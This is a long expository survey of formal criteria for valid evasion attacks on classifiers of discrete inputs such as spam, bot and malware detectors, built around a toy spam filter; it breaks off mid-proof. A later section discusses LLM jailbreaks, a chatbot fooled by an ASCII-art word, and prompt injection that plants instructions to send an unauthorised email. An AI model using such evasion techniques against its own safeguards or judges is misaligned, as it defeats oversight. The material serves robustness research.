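# Formal criteria for valid evasion attacks on classifiers of text, programs and other discrete inputs

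## Evasion attacks on classifiers of text, programs and records

An evasion attack is a change to an input that makes an already trained classifier give it the wrong label. For example, a spammer might reword a message until the filter lets it through, or the operator of an automated social-media account might adjust its activity until a bot detector classifies it as human. Much of the literature calls the altered input an adversarial example. The attacker changes only the input; tampering with the training data is a separate kind of attack, called poisoning.

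Most research on evasion concerns images, where an attacker can change every pixel slightly and still have an image. Emails, programs, network records and user accounts are harder to change without making them invalid. A careless change can stop a program from running, alter the meaning of a sentence, or create a record that no real system could have produced. Researchers have therefore proposed formal criteria that a change must meet to count as a valid attack, and anyone who runs or reads a test of a classifier's robustness has to decide which criteria apply.

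### Scores and thresholds

A classifier is a function that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. Classifiers that screen for spam, fraud or bots typically compute a numerical score and compare it with a decision threshold. In *Evading Classifiers in Discrete Domains with Provable Optimality Guarantees* (Kulynych, Hayes and colleagues, 2018), the classifier labels an input x as 1 if its score f(x) is greater than the threshold θ, and as 0 otherwise.

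A toy spam filter shows the parts. It counts four words and computes

f = 2·(free) + 3·(prize) − 2·(meeting) − 1·(lunch),

with a threshold of 4. The message "Free prize inside" scores 5, so the filter marks it as spam. If the sender adds "See you at the meeting", the score falls to 3 and the message reaches the inbox. A second mention of the meeting brings it down to 1. The extra margin is worth having, as Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, argued in a paper that first appeared in 2013: the defender can stop an input that barely crosses the threshold by moving the threshold a little, so a sensible attacker pushes the score as low as the constraints permit.

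Kulynych and colleagues attacked a bot detector that works the same way on a larger scale. It is a logistic regression, which converts a weighted sum into a confidence between 0 and 1. They trained it on Twitter accounts with fewer than 1,000 followers that people had labelled as bots or humans. Its inputs include the account's age, the numbers of tweets and replies, and the apps that posted the tweets. With the cut-off at 0.5, it labelled 88% of test accounts correctly.

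### From objects to vectors

Both classifiers take as input a vector of numbers computed from the message or account. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) calls the set of real objects the problem space, Z, and the set of numerical vectors the feature space, X. The feature mapping φ: Z → X turns an object z into its vector x = φ(z). For the toy filter, φ("Free prize inside") = (1, 1, 0, 0).

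Mapping a text to a vector of word counts loses information. "The prize is free, the lunch is not" and "The lunch is free, the prize is not" make opposite claims but have the same vector, even if the filter counts every word in the language. Nobody can tell from the vector which text it came from.

Some vectors also correspond to no possible object. For example, no message contains the word "free" 0.8 times or −1 times. For the bot detector, Kulynych and colleagues sorted each numerical quantity into 20 buckets and gave each bucket its own entry, equal to 1 if the account falls in that bucket and 0 if not. A vector that puts the same account in two age buckets at once describes no possible account, even though every entry is a permissible 0 or 1. For network traffic, *A Three-Axis Stress Test of LLM vs Classical ML* (2026) mentions negative byte counts and fractional packet counts, which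 appear when an attacker blends the features of two records without further checks.

φ usually has no inverse, because it is neither injective (different objects can share a vector) nor surjective (some vectors have no object). For programs, *REPLICANT* (2026) adds that φ is not differentiable, so there is no derivative to show how a slight change in the code affects the features.

### The standard attack on images

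The usual attack on image classifiers depends on derivatives. Training a classifier lowers a loss, L, which measures how badly its output fits the true label y. The gradient of the loss with respect to the input gives how fast the loss rises as each pixel value rises. An attacker who keeps changing the pixel values in the direction of the gradient raises the loss and makes the classifier steadily more wrong.

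To keep the picture recognisable, the attacker stays inside a norm ball, the set of all inputs within a fixed distance ε of the original. Under the common ℓ∞ norm, distance means the largest change to any single pixel value. The fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, takes one step to a corner of that ball:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y)).

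Projected gradient descent takes many smaller steps of size α. After each step, it moves any point that has left the ball back to the nearest point inside. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) made it the reference attack for their robust-training method in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*.

Such small changes work because they add up. Goodfellow and colleagues showed that the sign step shifts a linear score by εmn, where n is the number of inputs and m is the average magnitude of the weights. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so changing each by 0.007, about the smallest step that an 8-bit image can record, shifts the score by roughly 1,050 times m. Classifiers trained to resist these attacks still lose accuracy to them. In *VanillaBench* (2026), one such model for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, correctly labels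 78.80% of clean images and 62.12% under attack, with ε at 4/255 of the pixel range.

The ball is a reasonable rule for images because every point in it is an image once its pixel values are clipped and rounded, the attacker can set each pixel independently, and people see the same picture if the distance is small enough. Mądry and colleagues chose the ball to capture this visual similarity and noted that more comprehensive notions of similarity were still needed.

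### Why the attack does not carry over

Liu, Ma and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Robust Context-Aware Detection of Malicious Instructions in Text*, say that most work on evasion makes three unrealistic assumptions: attackers change features directly, features are continuous, and a norm bounds the change. They study text, but the same assumptions also fail for programs and account records.

Continuity fails because there are no small steps between discrete inputs. With ε = 0.2, the gradient sign step on the toy filter lowers the counts of "free" and "prize" from 1 to 0.8 and raises the other two from 0 to 0.2. The score drops from 5 to 3.4, which is under the threshold, but no message has fractional word counts. Rounding them to whole numbers restores the original counts. Biggio and colleagues suggested a partial fix for discrete spaces, in which the attacker moves to the feasible neighbour whose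 change aligns best with the gradient, provided that the move actually lowers the attacker's objective. This condition is needed because a gradient describes the score only near the point where it was computed, and changing one whole word may be too large a step.

The attacker also has to produce an actual object, and without an inverse of φ, a successful feature vector does not provide one. The difficulty depends on the mapping. An attacker can easily reach a target keyword count by inserting keywords. Counts of n-grams, which are short runs of consecutive items, are harder to match because the runs overlap and one edit changes several counts. Eykholt, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *URET*, a toolkit for robustness tests on many input types, give the example of malware detectors that compute features such as file length, file type and imported libraries from a binary file. Gradients cannot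 pass back through that computation, so the attacker must search for changes to the file itself that bring its features close to the desired vector. As Pierazzi and colleagues observe, the additions needed to keep the object valid can alter further features.

The size of a change is a poor guide to how much it alters an input's meaning or function. Inserting "not" adds one word to a sentence and reverses its meaning, while a good paraphrase may replace every word and keep the meaning. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, cites an extreme case in which a chatbot refused a forbidden word but responded to a drawing of that word made of typed characters. The two prompts meant the same thing but shared little text. One wrong byte can stop a program from running, while a long stretch of unused code may have no effect on what the program does. In bot detection, Kulynych and colleagues point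 out that a bot account remains a bot however much its operator alters it, so no distance limit is needed to preserve the true label. A limit in this case can only represent the attacker's budget.

### What the attacker knows

The gradient attack requires white-box access, which NIST defines as full knowledge of the system, including its training data and architecture. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about the model beyond its responses to queries, which may be scores or only labels. A gray-box attacker has partial knowledge, for example of the features but not the trained weights. Evaluators use white-box attacks to examine the worst case, even though few real attackers know that much.

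An attacker's lack of access to a classifier protects it less than it seems, because the attacker can train a surrogate classifier, attack that, and hope the result transfers to the real target. Kulynych and colleagues took accounts altered to evade their logistic regression and tested them on four other models. Depending on the model, 38% to 74% of the accounts also evaded detection. The range rose to 84% to 100% when the original attack aimed for 75% confidence in the wrong label.

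Even a black-box attacker needs to know which changes could affect the classifier's score. *Wild Patterns*, a history of the field (Biggio and Roli, 2017), gives the example of an attacker who modifies a program by adding code that never runs, when the detector only observes what programs do as they run. The features stay the same, so the score does too. A test therefore has to state which changes the attacker can make, whatever access it assumes. A white-box attack on feature vectors can easily end at a vector that no real input could produce. An attacker who can only submit real files or messages avoids this problem, though the file may be broken or the message meaningless.

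### Two errors in a robustness test

Criteria for valid attacks keep a robustness test from counting impossible attacks or missing feasible ones. Testing the toy filter with a ball of radius 0.2 produces both errors. The test reports a successful evasion at (0.8, 0.8, 0.2, 0.2), which doesn't represent a possible message, since the only whole-number vector in the ball is the original. It also misses the message with "meeting" added, which evades the filter but lies at distance 1.

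Kulynych and colleagues measured the first error on their bot detector. For each bot account, they computed the smallest total change that flips the label using only permitted edits, and compared it with the smallest change that flips the label when the vector may take any values. The largest gap was 26-fold, rising to 486-fold when the attacker wanted 75% confidence. A norm over continuous vectors can therefore badly misstate how much work an attacker faces. The detector was still unsafe, since 2.2 feature changes on average were enough to evade it.

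Eykholt and colleagues trained a classifier to resist adversarial feature vectors from an image-style attack, which did not require the vectors to match any real object. They then attacked the classifier with valid objects. Its accuracy under attack was higher than an ordinary classifier's (29% against 19%), but its accuracy on unaltered inputs was lower (82% against 92%).

Searching only for the smallest successful change can also miss attacks. Biggio and Roli call it a misconception that adversarial examples should be minimal. Small changes show how sensitive a classifier is, but an attacker who can make larger changes will make them. Biggio and Roli therefore recommend plotting accuracy against increasingly strong attacks.

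### From spam filters to a list of criteria

Research on evading text classifiers predates the work on images. Biggio and Roli trace the field to 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues, followed soon after by Lowd and Meek, showed that a few well-chosen word changes could defeat linear spam filters. The attacker changed the words with the largest weights first, to alter as few words as possible and keep the message readable. Readability was thus already an implicit criterion, with the number of changed words as a proxy for it.

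Many researchers then hoped that nonlinear classifiers would be harder to evade. In 2013 Šrndić and Laskov reported that their most aggressive strategy against a nonlinear detector of malicious PDF files succeeded on only 0.025% of the malicious examples, and they attributed this to the detector's nonlinearity. Biggio and colleagues replied with an attack designed for nonlinear classifiers. It minimises the classifier's score g(x) by gradient descent, subject to a maximum distance d(x, x⁰) ≤ d_max from the original x⁰. Because scores are unreliable where training data are sparse, an optional term draws the search towards known legitimate samples.

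They demonstrated it first on images of handwritten digits, where the classifier labeled a "3" as a "7" even though it hardly resembled one, and then on PDF files, with counts of structural keywords as the features. Removing content from a PDF tends to corrupt it, but adding content is easy, so they required that no count decrease: x⁰ ≤ x. They measured distance as the number of added keywords. Five to ten additions were almost always enough to evade a linear classifier, and attacks using a surrogate trained on 100 samples did nearly as well as those with full knowledge of the classifier. Neural networks looked much more robust until the attack included the extra term. Their scores are almost flat far from the threshold, so plain descent had stalled. The apparent robustness was therefore due to the search method, much as in Šrndić and Laskov's experiment.

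The PDF study thus defined the possible changes by an inequality on features. This worked because keyword counts are easy to turn back into files, and Biggio and colleagues acknowledged that other feature mappings are not easy to invert. When attention moved to deep networks and images from 2014 onwards, the norm ball became the usual constraint. Work on text, PDFs, source code and malware continued in parallel, with each study stating only some of its requirements, until Pierazzi and colleagues published the first combined list of criteria for attacks on real objects in 2020.

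## Writing down what counts as a valid attack

Pierazzi and colleagues wrote their criteria as four constraints on the attacker's search for the change that best fools the classifier. Other researchers define validity by what changes cost the attacker, by functions that produce only working objects, or by how similar the changed object must be to the original. The same attack can be valid under one definition and invalid under another, and the toy spam filter shows where. Below, z is the original object, z′ the changed one, y the original's label and t the label that the attacker wants.

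### Four constraints on a search

The search needs a quantity to minimise. A classifier with several classes computes a score sᵢ(x) for each class i and picks the class with the highest score. The attacker's margin,

m_t(x) = max_{i≠t} sᵢ(x) − s_t(x),

is the lead of the strongest rival class over the target class. The classifier assigns label t when the margin drops below zero. An attacker who wants to be well clear of the boundary can demand m_t(x) < −κ for some positive κ. For the toy filter, the target is the inbox and the margin is f − 4. "Free prize inside" scores 5, so its margin is 1. Adding "See you at the meeting" brings the margin to −1, which is enough to evade the filter but not enough if κ = 2.

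A transformation is a function T: Z → Z that adds, removes or modifies parts of an object, and an attacker can apply several in a row. Pierazzi and colleagues place four constraints on such a sequence.

The first constraint is a set 𝒯 of available transformations, meaning the changes the attacker can make automatically. For example, a spammer who has to deliver an advertisement word for word might only be able to append ordinary sentences from a list.

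A suite of automated tests, Υ, checks that semantics are preserved. Each test compares z′ with z and passes if the two behave alike. For a program, a typical test feeds both versions the same input and checks that they produce the same output. Pierazzi and colleagues use tests because no procedure can decide for every pair of programs whether they are equivalent, so passing shows only that z′ and z behave alike on the tests in Υ. For the spam message, a test could check that the words "Free prize inside" still appear in that order.

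Plausibility is a set Π of tests, usually manual, applied to z′ alone. The object passes if a person takes it for an ordinary example of its kind. The spammer's tester could show the message to a few people and ask whether it looks like a normal email.

The last constraint, robustness to preprocessing, is a set Λ of operators A that imitate what a system may do to its inputs without any machine learning, such as compressing an image or removing dead code from a program. Every operator must leave the modified object z′ unchanged, so A(z′) = z′. Suppose the mail server deletes repeated sentences. A message that contains "See you at the meeting" twice then fails the constraint, but one that adds "See you at the meeting. Lunch after the meeting?" passes. Its two mentions of "meeting" lower the original score of 5 by 4 points, and "lunch" lowers it by 1 more, to 0.

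The attack as a whole, their Definition 14, is to

minimise m_t(φ(T(z))) over sequences T of transformations in 𝒯,

subject to

- ⟦T(z)⟧^τ = ⟦z⟧^τ for every test τ in Υ,
- π(T(z)) = 1 for every test π in Π,
- A(T(z)) = T(z) for every operator A in Λ.

Here ⟦z⟧^τ is the behaviour of z under test τ. Pierazzi and colleagues write Γ = {𝒯, Υ, Π, Λ} for the set of four constraints and call a sequence valid if it satisfies all of them. They also prove theorems relating the existence of such an attack to how Γ restricts the possible feature vectors.

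They write the features of the changed object as x + δ* + η, where δ* is the best change when only the feature vector is considered and η is the side-effect features. Suppose the spammer wants one more "meeting" and appends "Are you free for the meeting?" The sentence also contains "free", which adds 2 points and cancels the gain, so the score stays at 5.

Definition 14 does not penalize changes. On the toy filter, each further mention of a meeting lowers the score by 2, so the score has no minimum unless some reader in Π rejects messages that are only about meetings. Human judges thus limit the changes, as a budget does in other definitions. The preprocessing constraint is stricter than an attacker needs. A server that converts every message to lower case alters the spam and so makes it invalid, even if the filter ignores capitals and the score stays the same. A tester who cares only about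 evasion could instead require that A(z′) still get the wrong label.

The four constraints leave a lot for the tester to define, so two attacks can both meet the plausibility criterion on very different evidence. Pierazzi and colleagues tabulated published attacks from several fields. In image attacks, a single norm bound served as both the semantic and the plausibility criterion. A text attack preserved meaning by substituting look-alike characters or words with similar vectors, and supported its plausibility with a user study, but did not consider preprocessing. An audio attack survived MP3 compression but not playback over the air. For PDF files, "plausible" meant only that a reader program could open the file, which is closer to a test of function than to a human judgement.

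### Changes with prices

Spammers pay for their changes, if only because a clumsier message sells less. Kulynych and colleagues put such prices into the definition itself. Their transformation graph G = (V, E, ω) has a node for every object that the attacker can craft. A directed edge in E leads from one object to another if the attacker can turn the first into the second in one step, and ω gives each edge a positive price. The price of a chain of steps is the sum of its edges, and C_G(z, z′) is the price of the cheapest chain from z to z′. The attacker's problem is to

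minimise C_G(z, z′) over all z′ that are reachable from z, subject to goal(z′).

The attacker's goal is for the classifier to assign the target label with at least a chosen confidence l, which plays the same role as κ. The minimum cost of reaching this goal is the minimal adversarial cost for z. Kulynych and colleagues use it as a measure of robustness, with higher values meaning greater robustness.

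For the spam message, suppose appending "See you at the meeting" has a cost of 1 and replacing "free" with "complimentary" has a cost of 2. Either change lowers the score from 5 to 3, so the minimum-cost attack is to append the sentence, at a cost of 1. If the spammer wants a score of 1 or less, appending two sentences has a total cost of 2, compared with 3 for one change of each kind.

Kulynych and colleagues swap the objective and the constraint of Definition 14. Pierazzi and colleagues look for the lowest margin among valid changes, while Kulynych and colleagues require the wrong label and look for the change that takes the least effort. *A Formalization of Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (Dreossi, Ghosh and colleagues, 2019) treats the two as versions of one problem. It requires the changed input to belong to an admissible set, satisfy a distance constraint with parameter α, and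 shift the classifier's behaviour by at least β. An attacker can either minimise α or maximise β. The choice affects the result of a test. On the toy filter, the attack that takes the least effort stops after one sentence, while the strongest one keeps adding sentences for as long as the rules allow.

How realistic the graph is depends on its edges. In an example from Kulynych and colleagues, a bot detector looks at two features of an account, its age in days and its number of replies. Each node has up to four edges, leading to accounts that differ by one day or one reply, and every edge has a cost of 1. An operator can make an account older by waiting but can't make an existing account younger. An edge to a lower age therefore makes sense only if the operator sets up a new account, which may not cost the same as waiting.

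Each node is a whole object, so the cost of a change can depend on earlier changes. For example, adding a second sentence about the meeting could have a higher cost than adding the first. The graph also does not depend on the classifier, so a tester can run the same attacker against several detectors and compare the costs. The tester could also delete nodes that people find implausible, but the definition includes no procedure for finding them.

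### Changes that are valid by construction

Checking every candidate is slow when the check means running a program. Some earlier attacks on malware detectors made invasive changes and then executed each variant in an isolated environment to discard the broken ones. Demetrio, Coull and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial EXEmples*, a survey and experimental study of attacks on Windows malware detectors, avoid this step by restricting the changes. They define a manipulation function

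h: Z × U → Z,

where Z contains only functioning programs and U is a set of parameter vectors. For every u in U, the program h(z, u) behaves like z but has a different representation as a file. The attack is then to

minimise L(φ(h(z, u)), t) over u in U,

where the loss L is low when the classifier assigns the target label. No other constraint is left, since every u gives a valid object.

In the spam case, the attacker has a list of 100 ordinary sentences, and u is a row of 100 zeros and ones that marks which of them to append. All 2¹⁰⁰ settings of u leave the advertisement intact, so the attacker can search among them without checking after each step that the message still offers a prize.

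The guarantee depends entirely on the argument that h preserves behaviour. If that argument is wrong, for instance because one of the 100 sentences reads "Please ignore the above", no later test catches the error. Pierazzi and colleagues accept validity by construction as one way to satisfy the semantic constraint and rely on it in their own attack on Android apps, but they also installed and started each altered app on an emulator to catch gross damage. The search also covers only the changes that h can make, so a spammer who rewords the offer may still evade a filter that withstands every appended sentence.

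### Thresholds on similarity

Rewording replaces the very words that a simple test would look for, so the tester needs some measure of how much of the meaning survives. Kuleshov, Nikishin and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying and Understanding Adversarial Examples in Discrete Input Spaces*, define an "adversarial synonym" of z as an object z′ that gets the label t and satisfies

d(z, z′) < γ,

where d gives one or more distances and γ holds a bound for each of them. The user chooses both.

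For text they use two distances. One compares meaning: they represent each text by the average of its word vectors, taken from an embedding that puts synonyms close together and does not merely group related words, and they require the two averages to lie within γ₁ of each other. The other uses a language model trained on the same kind of text, with the requirement

|log P(z′) − log P(z)| < γ₂.

The new text must be about as typical of spam messages, or of film reviews, as the original was. The bound works in both directions, so a change that makes a text far more typical also fails.

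For other data they use an all-or-nothing distance. DNA encodes proteins in groups of three letters called codons, and several codons can stand for the same amino acid. The distance between two sequences is zero if they differ only by such synonymous codons, and infinite otherwise. Since γ = 0 here, the inequality has to be ≤, as it is in their search algorithm. Two graphs have distance zero if one is a relabelling of the other. These definitions leave little doubt that the correct label stays the same, so a changed prediction is the classifier's mistake. A neural network's accuracy at recognising genes fell from 94.6% to 8.9% when the attack replaced 9–10% of the letters by swapping synonymous codons.

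Thresholds for text are less reliable. In one of their examples, a filter classified a loan offer as spam with complete confidence. After the attack changed "application" to "petition", "accepted" to "recognized" and "refinance" to "subprime", the filter classified the message as not spam with 89% confidence. The message is still obviously a loan offer, and in their human evaluation people classified altered texts about as well as the originals and rated the writing similarly. But "refinance" and "subprime" are not synonyms. Averaging makes such swaps easy to miss because replacing one word in a text of n words moves the average by only 1/n of the distance between the two word vectors. A fixed γ₁ therefore permits more total change in a long message than in a short one.

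For the toy filter, "Complimentary award inside" scores 0 and is a natural candidate under this definition, but the message with the added meeting is not. Kuleshov and colleagues distinguish the attacks they define from "concatenative" attacks, which append distracting material, and from obfuscated inputs that people perceive as noise, such as a sound that switches on a smartphone.

### Attackers who start from nothing

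Each of these definitions begins with an original z. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, ask where that original comes from and what really limits the attacker. They distinguish five cases:

- Indistinguishable perturbation: the attacker receives an object drawn from the data and may change it only in ways that no person can detect.
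- Content-preserving perturbation: the attacker again receives an object, but may change it visibly as long as the content survives. Someone who illegally streams a boxing match can crop the picture, because the viewers want to see the fight and do not mind.
- Non-suspicious input: the attacker may produce anything that looks real to a human observer.
- Content-constrained input: the attacker may produce anything that carries a required payload.
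- Unconstrained input: anything at all will do, as when a thief tries to unlock a stolen phone that uses face recognition.

Spam belongs to the content-constrained case, because the spammer needs a message that sells the product but it need not resemble an earlier one. Gilmer and colleagues show a picture that a spammer composed from scratch to get an advertisement past a filter. If c(z′) = 1 means that the message carries the payload, any z′ with c(z′) = 1 and m_t(φ(z′)) < 0 meets the attacker's needs. Unlike the tests in Υ, c does not compare z′ with an original. "A gift is waiting for you" makes much the same offer as "Free prize inside" and scores 0. Gilmer and colleagues credit earlier work on spam with a related distinction between spammers who must get one particular message through and those who are content with any.

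They found that more than fifty papers on defences used essentially the same rule, in which the attacker is given a random input and may change it only by a small distance in some norm. Yet they could not find a real system for which an attack had to be indistinguishable from the original input. They also think it implausible that malware authors would limit themselves to small changes to a randomly chosen sample.

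The choice of rule can reverse the result of a test. Gilmer and colleagues took the robust digit classifier of Mądry and colleagues, which had withstood many attacks within its norm ball, and altered the background of each image freely while leaving the digit unchanged. The classifier's accuracy dropped to 0%. In another attack, they drew a line across the image at a random angle, and the median number of tries before the classifier made a mistake was six.

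They also describe a "test set attack", in which the attacker changes nothing and hopes that the classifier already gets the starting object wrong. Unless the rules exclude it, this attack works against any classifier with a non-zero error rate. An attacker who can choose among many messages can sensibly send the ones that already pass. A defence that reduces ordinary accuracy makes this attack easier.

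### Comparing what the definitions can express

| Definition | Price of a change | Human judgement | Later preprocessing | No original object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pierazzi and colleagues | No term for it | Tests in Π | Operators in Λ | Not covered |
| Kulynych and colleagues | Edge prices ω | Only through the choice of nodes | Only through the choice of nodes | Not covered |
| Demetrio and colleagues | No term for it | No term for it | No term for it | Not covered |
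| Kuleshov and colleagues | No term for it | A language model as a stand-in | No term for it | Not covered |
| Gilmer and colleagues | Discussed, not formalised | The non-suspicious case | No term for it | Three of the five cases |

The criteria give different results even for very short messages. Consider "Free prize inside. See you at the meeting", "Complimentary award inside" and "A gift is waiting for you", all of which evade the toy filter. When addition is the only available transformation, Definition 14 admits only the first message, as does the manipulation function that appends sentences. The similarity thresholds favour the second. A transformation graph admits whichever messages its edges lead to. Only the content-constrained rule admits all three without further adjustment, because it requires only that the message make the offer.

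A tester can extend most of these definitions, for example by adding a price limit to Definition 14 or by starting the graph from an empty message. But with an empty starting message, the semantic tests have nothing to compare, so the tester must replace them with a payload test.

### One list, or rules for each application

Pierazzi and colleagues describe their four constraints as common to any attack on real objects, though they invite others to add to them. A common list is useful mainly because it makes omissions visible. When they compared earlier Android attacks, they found that one paper did not specify which preprocessing its attack could survive. That attack could also significantly change what the programs did, which may explain why many of the altered apps failed.

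The list is still in use. *REPLICANT* restates the four constraints as requirements for its attacks on malware detectors, and *More Is Never Less* (2026), a paper on defending such detectors, adopts them with 𝒯 restricted to additions. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space [Extended Version]* (Cortellazzi, Quiring and colleagues, 2025) renames the preprocessing criterion.

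The three-part definition of Dreossi and colleagues covers a wide range of attacks because a tester can put any requirement about meaning into either the admissible set or the distance. This generality is also a drawback, since the definition does not specifically require testers to consider human readers or preprocessing. A tester could satisfy it formally and overlook both.

Gilmer and colleagues argue that security papers should start from the application and justify their rules with at least one real system. They cite as a model a spam study by Sculley, Wachman and Brodley, which addressed something attackers were actually doing. Spammers were misspelling telltale words to get past filters, and the three researchers built a filter that resisted this trick, though it could still be fooled in other ways.

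*DroidBreaker* (2026), a study of attacks on Android malware detectors, takes this approach to the four constraints themselves. It keeps practical changes and preserved semantics but rejects robustness to preprocessing and plausibility as strict requirements. It argues that robust preprocessing may be harder to build than researchers often claim. Its argument against plausibility, which cites Gilmer and colleagues, is partly that no prior work has validated the notion empirically. This claim is too broad for other fields, since the attacks that Pierazzi and colleagues tabulated include one on text with a user study and one on source code with a survey of developers. If nobody has measured plausibility for malware, measuring it would be as reasonable as dropping the requirement.

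A better reason for keeping or dropping the criterion is whether anyone will look at the object. Recipients read the spam that gets through, so an implausible message fails at its purpose. Viewers of an illegal stream want the attacker to succeed. An analyst may never see a program that an automatic scanner clears. A general list of criteria is therefore best used as a set of questions that testers must answer for their application. "No human will inspect this" is an acceptable answer if the tester gives a reason for it.

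### Why language models make this harder

Classifiers have labels, so a tester can see when the output has changed. *Position* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2026; first posted in 2025) argues that both success and the permitted attack space are harder to define for large language models. Its clearest example is the jailbreak, an input that gets a model to produce harmful content despite its safeguards.

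Harmful content has no formal definition. Early studies searched the model's answer for set phrases, while researchers now usually ask another language model to judge it. Many of these judges count any answer other than a refusal as a successful attack, even when the content is harmless. A defence that filters answers by much the same standard as the judge can also achieve a near-perfect score while letting through harmful answers that both miss.

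The attack space is open for a different reason. A harmful answer is unacceptable whatever the prompt, so no original input limits what the attacker may write. This puts jailbreaks in the unconstrained case of Gilmer and colleagues. With images, by contrast, the correct label depends on the input, and replacing a photograph of a cat with one of a dog is not an attack, so researchers limited how the attacker could change the original picture. Some successful jailbreaks are trivial, such as when a user supplies a harmful passage and asks the model to repeat it. The output is harmful but reveals no meaningful weakness. Rando and colleagues see no universal standard for separating such prompts from valid attacks.

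They argue that jailbreaks are hard to define, even if the model only has to avoid certain outputs in every context, because people can express the same knowledge in many ways and an attacker can split a harmful request into innocent-looking questions. They concede that some goals are easy to check. In a prompt injection, for example, an attacker plants instructions in material that a model processes, and the aim may be as definite as sending an unauthorised email.

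The argument applies only in part to text classifiers. Anyone can check whether a spam filter's label changed. But when a classifier screens prompts for harmful requests, someone must also decide whether a reworded prompt is still harmful, so a valid attack is again hard to define.

Rando and colleagues recommend that papers state whether they investigate a real vulnerability or try to advance scientific understanding. For scientific work, they favour narrow, formal problems, such as attacks limited to a fixed-length prefix or to bounded edits of a sentence. This is compatible with Gilmer and colleagues' demand for realism, as long as nobody presents success on the narrow problem as security against real attackers.

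### Choices to make before a test

Kulynych and colleagues require the tester to define the transformation graph before running the attack. The other definitions need the same discipline. A tester who raises γ or drops a plausibility test after seeing the results can change the attack success rate without any change in the classifier. The following choices should be in writing beforehand:

- The attacker's goal, which may be one particular label or any wrong one, and the margin κ or confidence l that counts as success.
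- The source of the starting objects. The tester may draw them at random, let the attacker choose them, or provide none.
- The objects that count towards the success rate. Pierazzi and colleagues attacked only malware that the detector had caught, so as not to inflate the result, and left out apps on which their tool crashed. Their 100% success rate refers to the rest.
- The permitted changes, as a set of transformations, the edges of a graph or a manipulation function.
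- The property that must survive, and the evidence for it: a test suite, an argument from construction, a similarity threshold with its numerical value, or a payload test.
- The people who will judge plausibility, the question they will answer and the share of them who must accept the object, or else the reason why no human judgement is necessary.
- The preprocessing that the object will meet, and whether the object must come through it unchanged or only keep its wrong label.
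- The attacker's knowledge, the number of queries and the budget, together with the price of each change if prices matter.
- The order of play. Gilmer and colleagues point out that a defender who moves second has a large advantage if the attack procedure does not depend on the defender's model, because the defender can collect its outputs and train on them.

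## Relating feature changes to changes in real objects

Computing with feature vectors is much faster than building and checking thousands of messages or programs, so many attackers and testers first look for a vector that evades the classifier, then for an object that matches it. The object they find often has a different vector. Pierazzi and colleagues called the cause of this difference "side-effect features" and proved two theorems about what an attack on vectors implies for real objects.

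### Side-effect features

In the sum x + δ* + η, δ* is the change the attacker wanted, and η is the change in side-effect features, which happens only because the object had to stay valid. The unwanted "free" in "Are you free for the meeting?" was one example. Side effects can also help the attacker. For example, "Lunch after the meeting?" adds the word "lunch", which lowers the score by a further point.

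For a linear score with weights w, the effect is a simple sum:

f(x + δ* + η) = f(x + δ*) + w·η.

Adding one "meeting" to "Free prize inside" lowers its score from 5 to 3, one point below the threshold, so the attack still works if side effects add less than one point. An attacker who expects side effects can aim for a lower score than necessary to leave room for them.

The same edit can have different side effects in different objects. Suppose the filter records only whether each word occurs. Adding "Are you free for the meeting?" to "Claim your prize" switches on the "free" feature, but adding it to "Free prize inside" does not, because that message already contains the word.

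Depending on the feature mapping, a small edit can also change many features. If the filter used each word's share of the message instead of its count, the features for "free" and "prize" would each be 1/3 in "Free prize inside". Appending "See you at the meeting" makes the message eight words long, so both features would fall to 1/8 even though the edit leaves those two words unchanged.

Quiring, Maier and Rieck (2019), in *Misleading Authorship Attribution of Source Code using Adversarial Learning*, observed this spreading on a larger scale. They attacked two classifiers that identify the author of a C++ program by coding style, using edits such as replacing a for-loop with an equivalent while-loop. The programs came from 204 people and averaged 74 lines. The attack hid the true author in 99% of cases, usually by changing fewer than five lines. Yet for one classifier, most successful attacks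 altered about half of the features. Its weighting tied features together, and 53% of its features were non-zero for an average author. The other classifier had only 12% non-zero features, and fewer features changed.

Pierazzi and colleagues nevertheless list the side effects of this attack as approximately zero, probably because their definition covers only changes needed to keep the object valid. Here, most of the spread across features came from the mapping itself. The attack also had no target vector, so there was no δ* to measure a deviation from. Even with a target, the remainder φ(T(z)) − x − δ* can be misleading. If the ideal change removes "prize" but the sender has to keep the word, the remainder is nonzero for "prize" even though its count never changed. This ambiguity doesn't affect the theorems, which depend only on the total change, φ(T(z)) − x.

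### Aiming at one vector and landing on another

Pierazzi and colleagues compare side effects to projection, the step in projected gradient descent that moves a point outside the permitted ball back into it. In their diagram, the vectors of valid objects form two separate regions. The attacker starts in one region, follows the gradient to x + δ*, which lies outside both, and must then move by η to a point inside one of the regions.

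The comparison is helpful but incomplete. A formula gives the nearest point of a ball, but no formula describes the set of messages that read like ordinary email. The nearest valid vector may also be a poor choice. Suppose the spammer wants to add one "meeting" to "Free prize inside" but can only append one of two sentences. Appending "Are you free for the meeting?" puts the message one word count away from the target and leaves the score at 5. Appending "Lunch before the meeting or lunch after?" puts it two counts away but lowers the score to 1. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) makes the same point about network traffic, where the best real attack need not resemble the target features.

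An attacker who has no exact inverse of φ can use an approximate one, φ̃⁻¹. *PAD* (2023), a paper on defending malware detectors, writes the resulting error as φ(φ̃⁻¹(x′)) ≠ x′, meaning that the program built from the target vector x′ has a different feature vector. The target may also require parts that the object lacks. In *Tarallo* (2025), a study of detectors that monitor running programs, the feature-space solution could include calls to system functions that the original program did not import.

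### A real attack requires a feature-space attack

The theorems compare two sets of feature changes. Let Ω be the feature-space constraints, P the set of changes δ that satisfy them, and R the set of changes that valid transformation sequences produce from the object z. A sequence is valid if it satisfies all four constraints in Γ.

Theorem 1 states that a valid attack on z exists only if some change in P gives the vector the target label. The proof takes four steps:

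1. Suppose a valid sequence T gives z the label t, so that m_t(φ(T(z))) < 0.
2. Let δ = φ(T(z)) − x be the total change in features, including every side effect. By definition, δ is in R.
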